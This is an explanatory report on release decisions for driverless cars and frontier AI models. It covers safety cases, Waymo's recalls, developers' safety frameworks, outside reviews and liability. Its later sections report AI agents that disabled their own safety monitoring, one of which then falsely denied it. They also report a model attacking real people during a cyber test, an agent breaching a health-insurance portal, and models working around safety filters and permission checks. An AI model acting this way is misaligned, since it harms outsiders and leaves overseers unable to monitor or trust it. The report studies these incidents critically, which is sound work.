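Improving a car's results on some criteria can easily worsen its results on others. A car that stops whenever its software is uncertain will do badly on impeded progress, but if engineers make it too reluctant to stop, it will break traffic rules.

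#### No single score and no published targets

Waymo's leaders consider the twelve results together and make a judgement, rather than adding them into one score. Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate a meaningful total from such different sources of harm. A company has no obvious way to add a crash rate to a cybersecurity weakness, for example. No criterion formally outranks the others, and one bad result seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

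This keeps a good average from hiding a serious weakness. But it gives the company a lot of discretion, because a reader can't tell how bad one result has to be before good results elsewhere can't make up for it.

The paper also leaves out the numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure, and that Waymo has published some targets elsewhere. The first reason has some merit, since a number without an agreed method can mislead. Still, an outsider who knows the criteria but not the targets can't tell whether a release passed easily, barely passed, or passed because Waymo had relaxed a target.

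#### Who decides

Each method has an owner, who recommends targets and writes a report on every release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews those reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets before the review and makes the final decision on the release.

The Board also decides how to launch. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, limit the fleet's total mileage, give more of that mileage to some cities than others, and set the pace of the rollout. These limits matter because the expected harm depends on how much the cars drive as well as how safely.

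After launch, staff compare the cars' performance with the predictions used to approve the launch. Suppose Waymo predicted one minor crash per million miles and allowed 5 million miles in the first phase. It would expect five crashes. If the prediction were right, there would be a 24% chance of seven or more crashes, but only about a 0.5% chance of 12 or more. If 12 or more did happen, the prediction would probably be wrong.

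The same check is nearly useless for rare events. If Waymo predicted one death per 100 million miles and the true rate were ten times higher, there would still be a 61% chance of no deaths in those 5 million miles.

### One branch of a safety case

Waymo distinguishes the methods it uses to approve releases from its safety case, which argues that those methods work. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo constructs that argument. It describes itself as "a methods paper, not a results paper", so it does not contain the safety case itself.

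A safety case divides one large claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test. For example, one branch of claims might cover school buses. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out.

The **claim** is that a car which has stopped for a school bus will stay still until the bus turns off its stop signals. The **argument** connects the evidence to the claim: the car detects the signals, the software keeps it still while they are on, and a remote worker helps if the software's confidence is low. The **evidence** includes simulated encounters from different angles and in different light, runs on a closed track, records of real encounters, and tests of the remote workers.

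An **assumption** is something the argument depends on but the evidence does not establish. This branch of the argument depends on the assumptions that no other part of the software will override the instruction to stay still and that the remote worker will read the signals correctly. A good reviewer would spend more time on those two assumptions than on more simulated tests with buses.

Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in Texas, published its own framework in 2021. The framework's top claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: that the vehicles drive proficiently, that they fail safely, that the company keeps improving them, that they withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company is trustworthy. The school-bus branch would come under proficient driving. Publishing the claims lets outsiders look for missing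 ones, but they would need to see the evidence to judge whether the claims are true.

#### Who checks the company's case

A company that writes its own safety case, sets its own targets and earns money from the launch has a strong incentive to find its system safe. Favarò and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, because people can assemble them afterwards from favourable findings.

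Waymo tries to limit this bias by separating roles. The people who wrote its safety case did not develop or run the methods they were defending. Other experts in the company check their descriptions of those methods, and another reviewer looks for bias. This should catch some mistakes, but all the checking Favarò and colleagues describe is internal.

The usual response to this objection is independent assessment. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, calls for it, and Gatik, a driverless-truck company, has committed to having others validate its safety decisions. An outside assessor could see the unpublished targets, check whether they changed after the results came in, and question assumptions that staff have stopped noticing. But the company usually pays the assessor and controls much of what they see. Outside review is most convincing when the assessor can choose which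 records to examine and publish any disagreement.

US regulators do not generally approve a driving system before launch. In 2021 Waymo suggested that the federal government begin by having manufacturers certify their own safety cases. Under self-certification, much of the outside checking happens after the cars are on the road.

### Three routes to the public

**Waymo** has expanded its service by location and type of road. It launched its fully driverless public service in Phoenix in 2020 but, according to Fox News, it began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. A year later, it allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Adding freeways later makes sense because crashes there happen at higher speeds. It also lets Waymo take its cars off freeways without closing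 the whole service.

**Tesla** launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. At launch, it had published nothing comparable to Waymo's criteria. In January 2026 it began carrying passengers without an employee on board in some of the Austin cars, but kept employees in the others.

An employee in the car can prevent some harm, but the Tempe crash showed how poorly a person can monitor a car that rarely fails. Safe rides with an employee on board also don't show how the system would perform alone.

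Cruise, which General Motors controlled, expanded quickly in San Francisco and then lost its permits. On October 2, 2023, the software in one of its robotaxis misclassified a collision with a pedestrian as a side impact, so it pulled the car over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Koopman and Widen use this case to argue for banning certain outcomes.

Pulling over is normally safe, but here it made the injuries worse. A company therefore has to test what its system does after a failure as carefully as how it avoids one.

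Cruise met regulators the next day but did not clearly tell them about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended its driverless permits on October 24, citing risk to the public and misrepresentation. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

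The crash alone might have led to a recall and a pause. Concealing part of it also gave regulators reason to doubt everything else Cruise had told them. Such doubt is especially dangerous for a company whose safety case rests largely on its own data.

### Waymo's record in 2026

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. Even if the true benefit is somewhat smaller, this is a strong result and the best evidence for Waymo's approach.

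There is less evidence on deaths. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), recorded that Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about 2 million a week. At that pace it would have reached about 240 million by mid-November 2026, short of the 275 million miles without a death needed to show that its death rate is no higher than human drivers'. The fleet has grown, so the real total is probably higher. Those miles also cover many versions of the software.

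Waymo has filed several recalls over the same period. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update, and the cars can often stay in service.

| Recall | What the cars could do | State of the fix in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drive past a school bus with its signals on | Installed by November 2025; NHTSA is reviewing whether it was adequate |
| May 2026 | Slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road | Interim fix installed by the time of the filing |
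| June 2026 | Enter a freeway construction zone and drive at speed | Rollout began in June; similar incidents occurred in the autumn |
| November 2026 | Enter a closed freeway lane and keep going | Still in development |
| November 2026 | Respond wrongly to an officer directing traffic | Complete |

#### School buses

Waymo explained the school-bus fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software in some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that the cars were blocking it, and they drove on.

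Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. The company's Field Safety Committee decided on an urgent fix 38 days later, and staff finished installing it on November 17. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. Its Safety Board decided on a recall in December after considering, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

Eighteen days after the installation was complete, on December 5, Waymo said it believed the fix was sufficient. It declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Eighteen days was too short to be sure, because the 12 citations had come over about 50 days, or about four every 18 days. If the fix had removed only half the problem, there would still have been about a 12% chance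 of no citations in that time, rising to about 65% if it had removed nine-tenths.

Another failure followed in Austin on January 12, 2026. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

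These failures match the two assumptions in the hypothetical school-bus branch. In the autumn, another part of the software overrode the instruction to stay still. In January, a remote worker gave the wrong answer to the software's request for help. Updating the driving software alone would not have prevented the January mistake, so Waymo would also have needed to test its remote workers, for example with planted questions about buses.

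In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus safety violations it had identified happened after the recall fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later violations. School authorities had documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

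The fix may still have reduced violations. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the later period may be much longer. If there were 20 violations in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 30 school weeks, the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total count is not public, so outsiders can't calculate the actual change. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but the first known case in 2025 did not lead to a citation either.

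#### Closed freeway lanes and police signals

On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. NHTSA cited 13 cases in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May. Waymo filed a recall, began updating the software on June 16 and later resumed freeway rides.

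The problem came back, with eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101. The next day, another car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). Waymo's own committee had acted within a day in May, but in the autumn the company halted freeway rides nationwide only after the state's order, even though incidents had been happening since October. A company that resumes a service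 after a fix should decide in advance how many repeat incidents would lead it to suspend the service again.

Waymo filed its two November recalls in the same week, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision at an intersection. The car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

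Waymo said that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because 11 events without a collision are consistent with a collision risk of up to about 24% per event. The range could be wider, because several cars sometimes made the same mistake together.

### Edge cases that anyone could have listed

School buses, roadworks and police officers are ordinary sights on the road, but they are edge cases for testing because they account for so few of the miles a car drives. Waymo's cars drove 2 million miles a week, or about 18 million miles between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the fix. Twelve citations over that distance is one per 1.5 million miles. At that rate, test cars in ordinary traffic would have had to drive about 4.5 million miles for a 95% chance of encountering one such case. Some violations drew no citation,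 so the fault was probably more common, but it was still rare enough for a large road test to miss.

The fault needed both a stopped bus and a car whose software calculated that it was in the way. Scenario tests that combined the two could have found the fault with far less driving, but a test with only a stopped bus might well have passed. The freeway fault was similar. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that its cars could enter construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both.

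In both faults, one sensible aim could override another. Testers should therefore list the system's aims as well as the objects it might encounter, and create situations where two aims conflict. The refund agent needs the same test. Its instructions to resolve complaints quickly and to wait for proof of return may each work well until they conflict, for example when an angry customer says the parcel is in the post.

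The school-bus fault also shows that old evidence can quickly lose its value. Waymo's system had already driven more than 100 million miles when the new release made a previously harmless feature hazardous. When a company reruns its old scenarios after a change, it should therefore include scenarios for features it didn't change.

Waymo's crash record still suggests that its heavy testing is good at preventing common and serious collisions. But a low average crash rate is weak evidence of safety for a road worker behind a line of cones or a child getting off a bus, because encounters with them add so little to the total. Waymo's criteria do include separate checks for traffic rules and vulnerable road users, so the gap was probably in the scenarios, the targets or the testing of fixes, not in the list of criteria. Outsiders can't tell which, because the targets are unpublished.

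The DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return to California's freeways. By the rule of three, the cars would have to handle 3,000 different lane closures without a mistake to show that they enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closed lanes. Waymo can simulate many of these closures and try others with a trained specialist at the wheel, as it is still doing on freeways. The result will be convincing only if the closures include the kinds of layout that the cars got wrong after the June fix.

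## How AI developers decide to release their strongest models

The largest developers of general-purpose AI models test what a model is capable of, and use the results to decide how much protection it needs before release. They do this because they can't wait to count cases of the harms they worry about most, such as a user making a biological weapon with the model's help, when the first case could be a catastrophe. Waymo, by contrast, can count its cars' crashes and compare them with human drivers'.

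### From a dangerous capability to a decision

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy, often called a **frontier safety framework**, for deciding whether to release their strongest models. All three follow roughly the same steps. The company tests a new model for dangerous capabilities and compares the results with thresholds it has already set. If the model reaches a threshold, the policy requires certain safeguards. Staff write a report on the tests and safeguards, and a named executive or committee decides whether to release the model.

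A refund agent that makes too many mistakes fails the retailer's acceptance criterion and goes back for more work, but a developer can still release a model that crosses one of these capability thresholds if it adds stronger safeguards. The decision depends on whether those safeguards work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

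Anthropic ran many of the tests on a version without the usual refusals, because a model that declines to answer looks less capable than it is. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22. Biologists who tested the model gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, which means that it saved an expert a meaningful amount of time.

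Anthropic found it hard to be certain whether the model reaches CB-1, so it treated the model as if it did. The protections include automated filters on conversations, rewards for people who report ways to bypass the filters, and security against theft of the model. This is a sensible way to handle an unclear result, and it required little extra work because earlier models already had similar protections.

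Anthropic relied more on opinion when it decided that the model fell short of CB-2. It cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

A retailer choosing a model for its refund agent learns very little from developers' tests for catastrophic risk. A model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe can still refund the wrong customer, so the retailer has to run its own tests.

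### Who decides, and what would block a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) differ from Anthropic's policy mainly in what they cover and how they have changed. Developers revise these documents often, so some of the 2025 rules may be out of date.

| | Anthropic (2025 and 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
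|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", under the 2025 policy | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| What can block a release | The overall risk assessment, with less weight on single thresholds since February 2026 | Inadequate safeguards for a model rated "High" or "Critical" | An inadequate safety case for a threshold the model has reached |
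| Use inside the company | A review before internal use | Covers significant internal agents; "Critical" models need safeguards during development | Covers large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI-research abilities |
| Changes to thresholds | Revised those for automated AI research and new weapons in 2026 | Dropped persuasion as a tracked risk, and dropped the two lowest risk levels | Added one for harmful manipulation |

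In each case, the decision belongs to people who work for the developer.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve developers' safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that developers could feasibly make many of the commitments their policies lack.

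Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers' policies below 25% on defining how much risk the developer would accept, and scored seven at zero on internal audit. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. The researchers also found it unclear who made the final decision or could veto a release. Even a policy that names the chief executive as the decision-maker may not say whether anyone else can stop the launch.

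These grades measure what the companies promise in their policies, not what they do, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean it takes a third of the precautions it should. All six authors worked at SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for better risk management, and their criteria build on earlier work led by one of them. Other graders might weight the criteria differently, but they would struggle to read the policies as precise about risk tolerance.

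Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026 to put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. As with Waymo's twelve criteria, an outsider can't easily predict which result would stop a release.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers all of the company's models and lists further changes to two thresholds and to how the company reviews such reports. As with the retailer's acceptance criterion, a company should revise a threshold only before it sees the next results, and should explain why. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

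### One model with two levels of access

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release of Claude Mythos Preview, and gave access to only a handful of organisations. Less than three months later it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Anthropic offers one model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Anyone can use Fable, which has filters that block high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it. This lets legitimate security teams use abilities that anonymous users can't.

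A technique for getting round the filters soon led the US to impose export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When the models returned around July 1, Fable 5 had a new filter that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

Even a gap of up to 1% matters when someone can make many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A developer therefore also has to detect users who keep trying, and close those users' accounts.

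Anthropic used the same arrangement on November 9, 2026, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 went to all users, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2. The release required separate decisions about weapons, automated AI research and the model's own behaviour.

#### New weapons

Anthropic decided that the model did not reach CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes evidence from the system card. In one exercise, participants used the model to plan difficult research projects, and 27 of 32 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier model, was 8.4 days.

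No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz, a commentator who regularly reviews these documents, agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have changed it. Outsiders can see that the model improved, but without that number they can't tell how close it came to the threshold.

#### Automated AI research

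The closest decision concerned whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research, which might bring dangerous capabilities before anyone could prepare for them. In September, Anthropic had said that Mythos 5.1 did not cross this threshold because the company had not observed AI causing a sustained doubling of its rate of progress, and because the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones.

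METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined a version of Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on September 23, which was 47 days before the release. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results are easy to verify. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research but thought it unlikely, which supports Anthropic's second reason.

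The first reason is weaker. A few days before the release, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed.

An estimate of 1.9 with a range that reaches 3 doesn't rule out a doubling. The retailer would fail a refund agent on this result, because it compares its limit with the upper end of the plausible range. Anthropic's wording reverses the burden of proof, since the threshold applies only once the company has observed a doubling. For CB-1, though, Anthropic assumed the worst when unsure. A developer should choose one approach in advance, because otherwise it can pick whichever one allows the launch.

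#### The model's own behaviour

**Misalignment** means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low", but raised its estimate to "low" when it released the 5.1 models, after incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk was still "low" for Mythos 5.2.

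The higher rating didn't stop either release, so Anthropic will apparently accept a "low" risk. But no probability is attached to the word, so two people could agree that a risk is "low" when one means a 1 in 100 chance and the other means 1 in 100,000.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra its highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical". Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, one way for a model to reach this level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

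Test results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, support the rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

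The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is therefore strong evidence of what the models can do, but not of how often a member of the public could get them to do it.

GPT-6.2 Astra is publicly available despite its "Critical" rating, because in the framework that rating raises the standard that safeguards must meet rather than preventing release. The developer of a weaker model can argue that the model couldn't do much damage even without its filters. OpenAI can no longer make that argument about cyberattacks, so its case for release depends on how well the safeguards resist skilled people who have time to experiment.

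Such evidence also goes out of date quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. By December, two models could beat the institute's hardest network. A developer that reviewed its cyber thresholds once a year would have missed the whole change.

### What outside reviewers can check

Anthropic ran most of the 5.1 evaluations itself, though outside testers also contributed to its launch decision. METR has gone further by reviewing the company's reasoning as well as its models. For its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR received an unredacted copy of the report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly.

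METR was more critical in its October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

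METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself, because it may not hold for more capable models. If Anthropic's models are low-risk mainly because they can't do enough harm, each improvement in capability weakens the case that they are low-risk, and better safeguards have to make up for that.

The October review also shows why reviewers need access to confidential material. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

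METR's independence has limits. It evaluated Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, which removes one conflict of interest. But Anthropic provided access and some of the information, and could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. A developer could also decline to invite a critical reviewer back.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers depend on employees to explain how things really work, and a dispute at OpenAI has made it less certain that they will. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

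OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers it fired had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

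Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including details that would help an attacker, and an employee shouldn't decide alone to share them. But if staff believe that speaking frankly with a reviewer could get them fired, they will say less, whatever the true reason for these dismissals. A developer and its reviewer could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing which employees may speak, what they may share, and who settles disagreements.

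### Harm during testing and internal use

Release decisions matter less if a model can do harm before release. In a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as it usually did, and had the filters turned off.

In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

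In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

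This makes test recognition a more serious problem than it seemed with the refund agent. The worry there was that an agent would behave well because it recognised a test, whereas Mythos 5 did damage because it mistook real people for part of a test. Testers need real barriers around an experiment, such as blocking internet access, because they can't rely on the model to work out where the experiment ends.

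By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). This count doesn't measure the failure rate, because it includes only cases that OpenAI noticed and published, and a company that looks harder will find more.

In June, one of the agents breached a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

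In two other cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. An agent that can change its own monitoring has too much access, whatever its reasons. The retailer would make the same mistake if it let the refund agent edit its own payment cap.

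Developers often use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic says its engineers used the 5.2 models on large software migrations during prerelease testing. In mid-July, its most capable model was still unreleased. The *Risk Report* covers that model and describes a review that takes place before internal use.

A developer should apply much of its launch process, including limits on access and a tested way to stop the agent, before its own staff start using a model, because even rare misbehaviour adds up when use is heavy. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, usually to finish a user's task. If a company's staff and agents generated a million responses a day, that rate would still allow up to 100 such cases daily.

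Outside reviewers have also begun to assess AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of such agents for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot covered one month, so it can't show that the agents are safe for the rest of the year, but without it regulators and customers would have almost no independent evidence about models that the public can't use.

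### Releasing early in order to learn

OpenAI has long defended **iterative deployment**, releasing gradually stronger models instead of holding them back and then launching a very powerful one. In 2019 it published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, watching for misuse before releasing each larger one.

Supporters of early release argue that some problems appear only when many people use a system, so it is better to discover them while models are still weak enough for the mistakes to be bearable. A limited release may also be safer than no release if it gives security teams time to find and fix flaws with the model before attackers have one as good.

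The history of Fable and Mythos fits this argument fairly well. Anthropic first gave access to a few organisations, then added filters and released a public version. When a technique for bypassing the filters became a problem, the company could change the model's protections for every user at once. But testing before launch had missed a weakness serious enough to prompt government action.

Iterative deployment is essentially a staged release across a whole line of models, so it is just as likely as a staged release of one model to miss rare failures. If one of those failures is catastrophic, developers will discover it too late to prevent the harm.

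Small increases in risk can also add up to a large one unnoticed. If each new model carried 20% more risk than the last, and the company accepted each increase as modest, the risk would roughly double after four releases (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Mowshowitz similarly isn't convinced that the biology tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. A developer can guard against gradual drift by comparing each model with a fixed limit as well as with its predecessor.

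#### Competitive pressure

A developer learns from an early release only if it waits for the results. Competition discourages waiting, because customers can move to a rival within days. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully.

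Developers have some reason to measure risk relative to competitors, because withholding a dangerous capability prevents less harm if it is already available elsewhere. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk this way could lower standards across the industry. The argument is also much weaker for accidents than for misuse, because a rival's careless release doesn't make a company's own agent less likely to break into someone's computer.

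#### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. It loses these options if it publishes the **weights**, the numbers that make up the trained model. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, so anyone who obtained Fable's weights could run the model without its filters. This is why Anthropic counts protecting the weights from theft among its safeguards.

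Open-weight models trail the strongest closed models by roughly 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. A limited release may therefore give defenders only a short head start, even if the developer never publishes the model's weights. Organisations that can fix their systems within that time benefit most, while a hospital that updates its software once a year benefits much less.

A developer that releases a model's weights openly can apply what it learns from the release only to its next model. Its pre-release tests should therefore cover what the model can do after someone has deliberately removed its safeguards.

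#### Harm to outsiders

Like driverless cars, AI systems can harm people who never used them. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 targeted people who were not taking part. Nobody asked Australians whether an OpenAI agent could explore a Medicare portal.

Limiting the number of users doesn't protect people who don't use the agent if it has wide access. An agent with one user and an open internet connection can reach more strangers than a chatbot with a million users and no tools.

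The developer also has to tell people about an incident, because society can't learn from one it doesn't know about. For about three months, the Australian government couldn't check its own systems for damage or warn anyone affected. A developer that defends early release because it lets others adapt should agree beforehand to notify the victims of an incident within days rather than months.

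## Who answers for failures, and what the law requires

An organisation that paid for all the harm its system caused would have good reason to test it well. In practice, some harmed people never claim compensation, contracts and insurance shift the cost, and some losses are larger than a company can pay. The smaller the share of the cost an organisation expects to pay, the less testing it will want to buy, unless the law sets a minimum.

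### What the retailer pays for

In the earlier example, 30 more days of testing cost the retailer $90,000. The testing saved $360 a day in wrong payments, plus $274 a day by halving a 10% yearly chance of a $2 million fault. Suppose that fault is a leak of customers' records, and the customers bear any loss they don't recover from the retailer.

If they recover half, preventing leaks looks half as valuable to the retailer as it really is:

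| Share of the leak's cost that the retailer pays | Value to the retailer of halving the risk, per day | Payback time for the extra testing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $274 | 142 days |
| 50% | $137 | 181 days |
| 25% | $68 | 210 days |
| 0% | $0 | 250 days |

For a version that will last six months, testing is clearly worthwhile if the retailer pays for all the harm to customers. It roughly breaks even if the retailer pays for half and loses money if the retailer pays for less, although the harm is the same in every case.

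Wrong refusals are worse, because the retailer profits from them. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses ten customers a day, at $60 each, and two complain and get their money. The retailer keeps $480 a day that it owes. To cancel that gain, each successful complaint would have to cost the retailer $300 in total, five times the refund, because only one customer in five complains. Some refused customers will shop elsewhere, which gives the retailer another reason to prevent wrong refusals, but it may never connect the lost sales with the agent.

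### Who answers inside the organisation

Even when the retailer pays the full cost of a failure, the person who decided to launch may not share in it. A sales director whose bonus depends on a November launch loses nothing personally if the agent leaks records the following March. Internal rules therefore have to make someone responsible for the whole result, including failures after launch.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models divides this work into four responsibilities, which DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital department, examines in detail. The code is for developers of the most capable models, but a retailer could use the same division:

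| Responsibility | Who could hold it at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Risk ownership | The head of customer service, who answers for the agent's losses and complaints |
| Risk support and monitoring | A risk manager, who tracks errors and helps the owner reduce them |
| Risk assurance | An internal auditor, who checks whether the controls work |
| Risk oversight | A board committee, which can question the other three |

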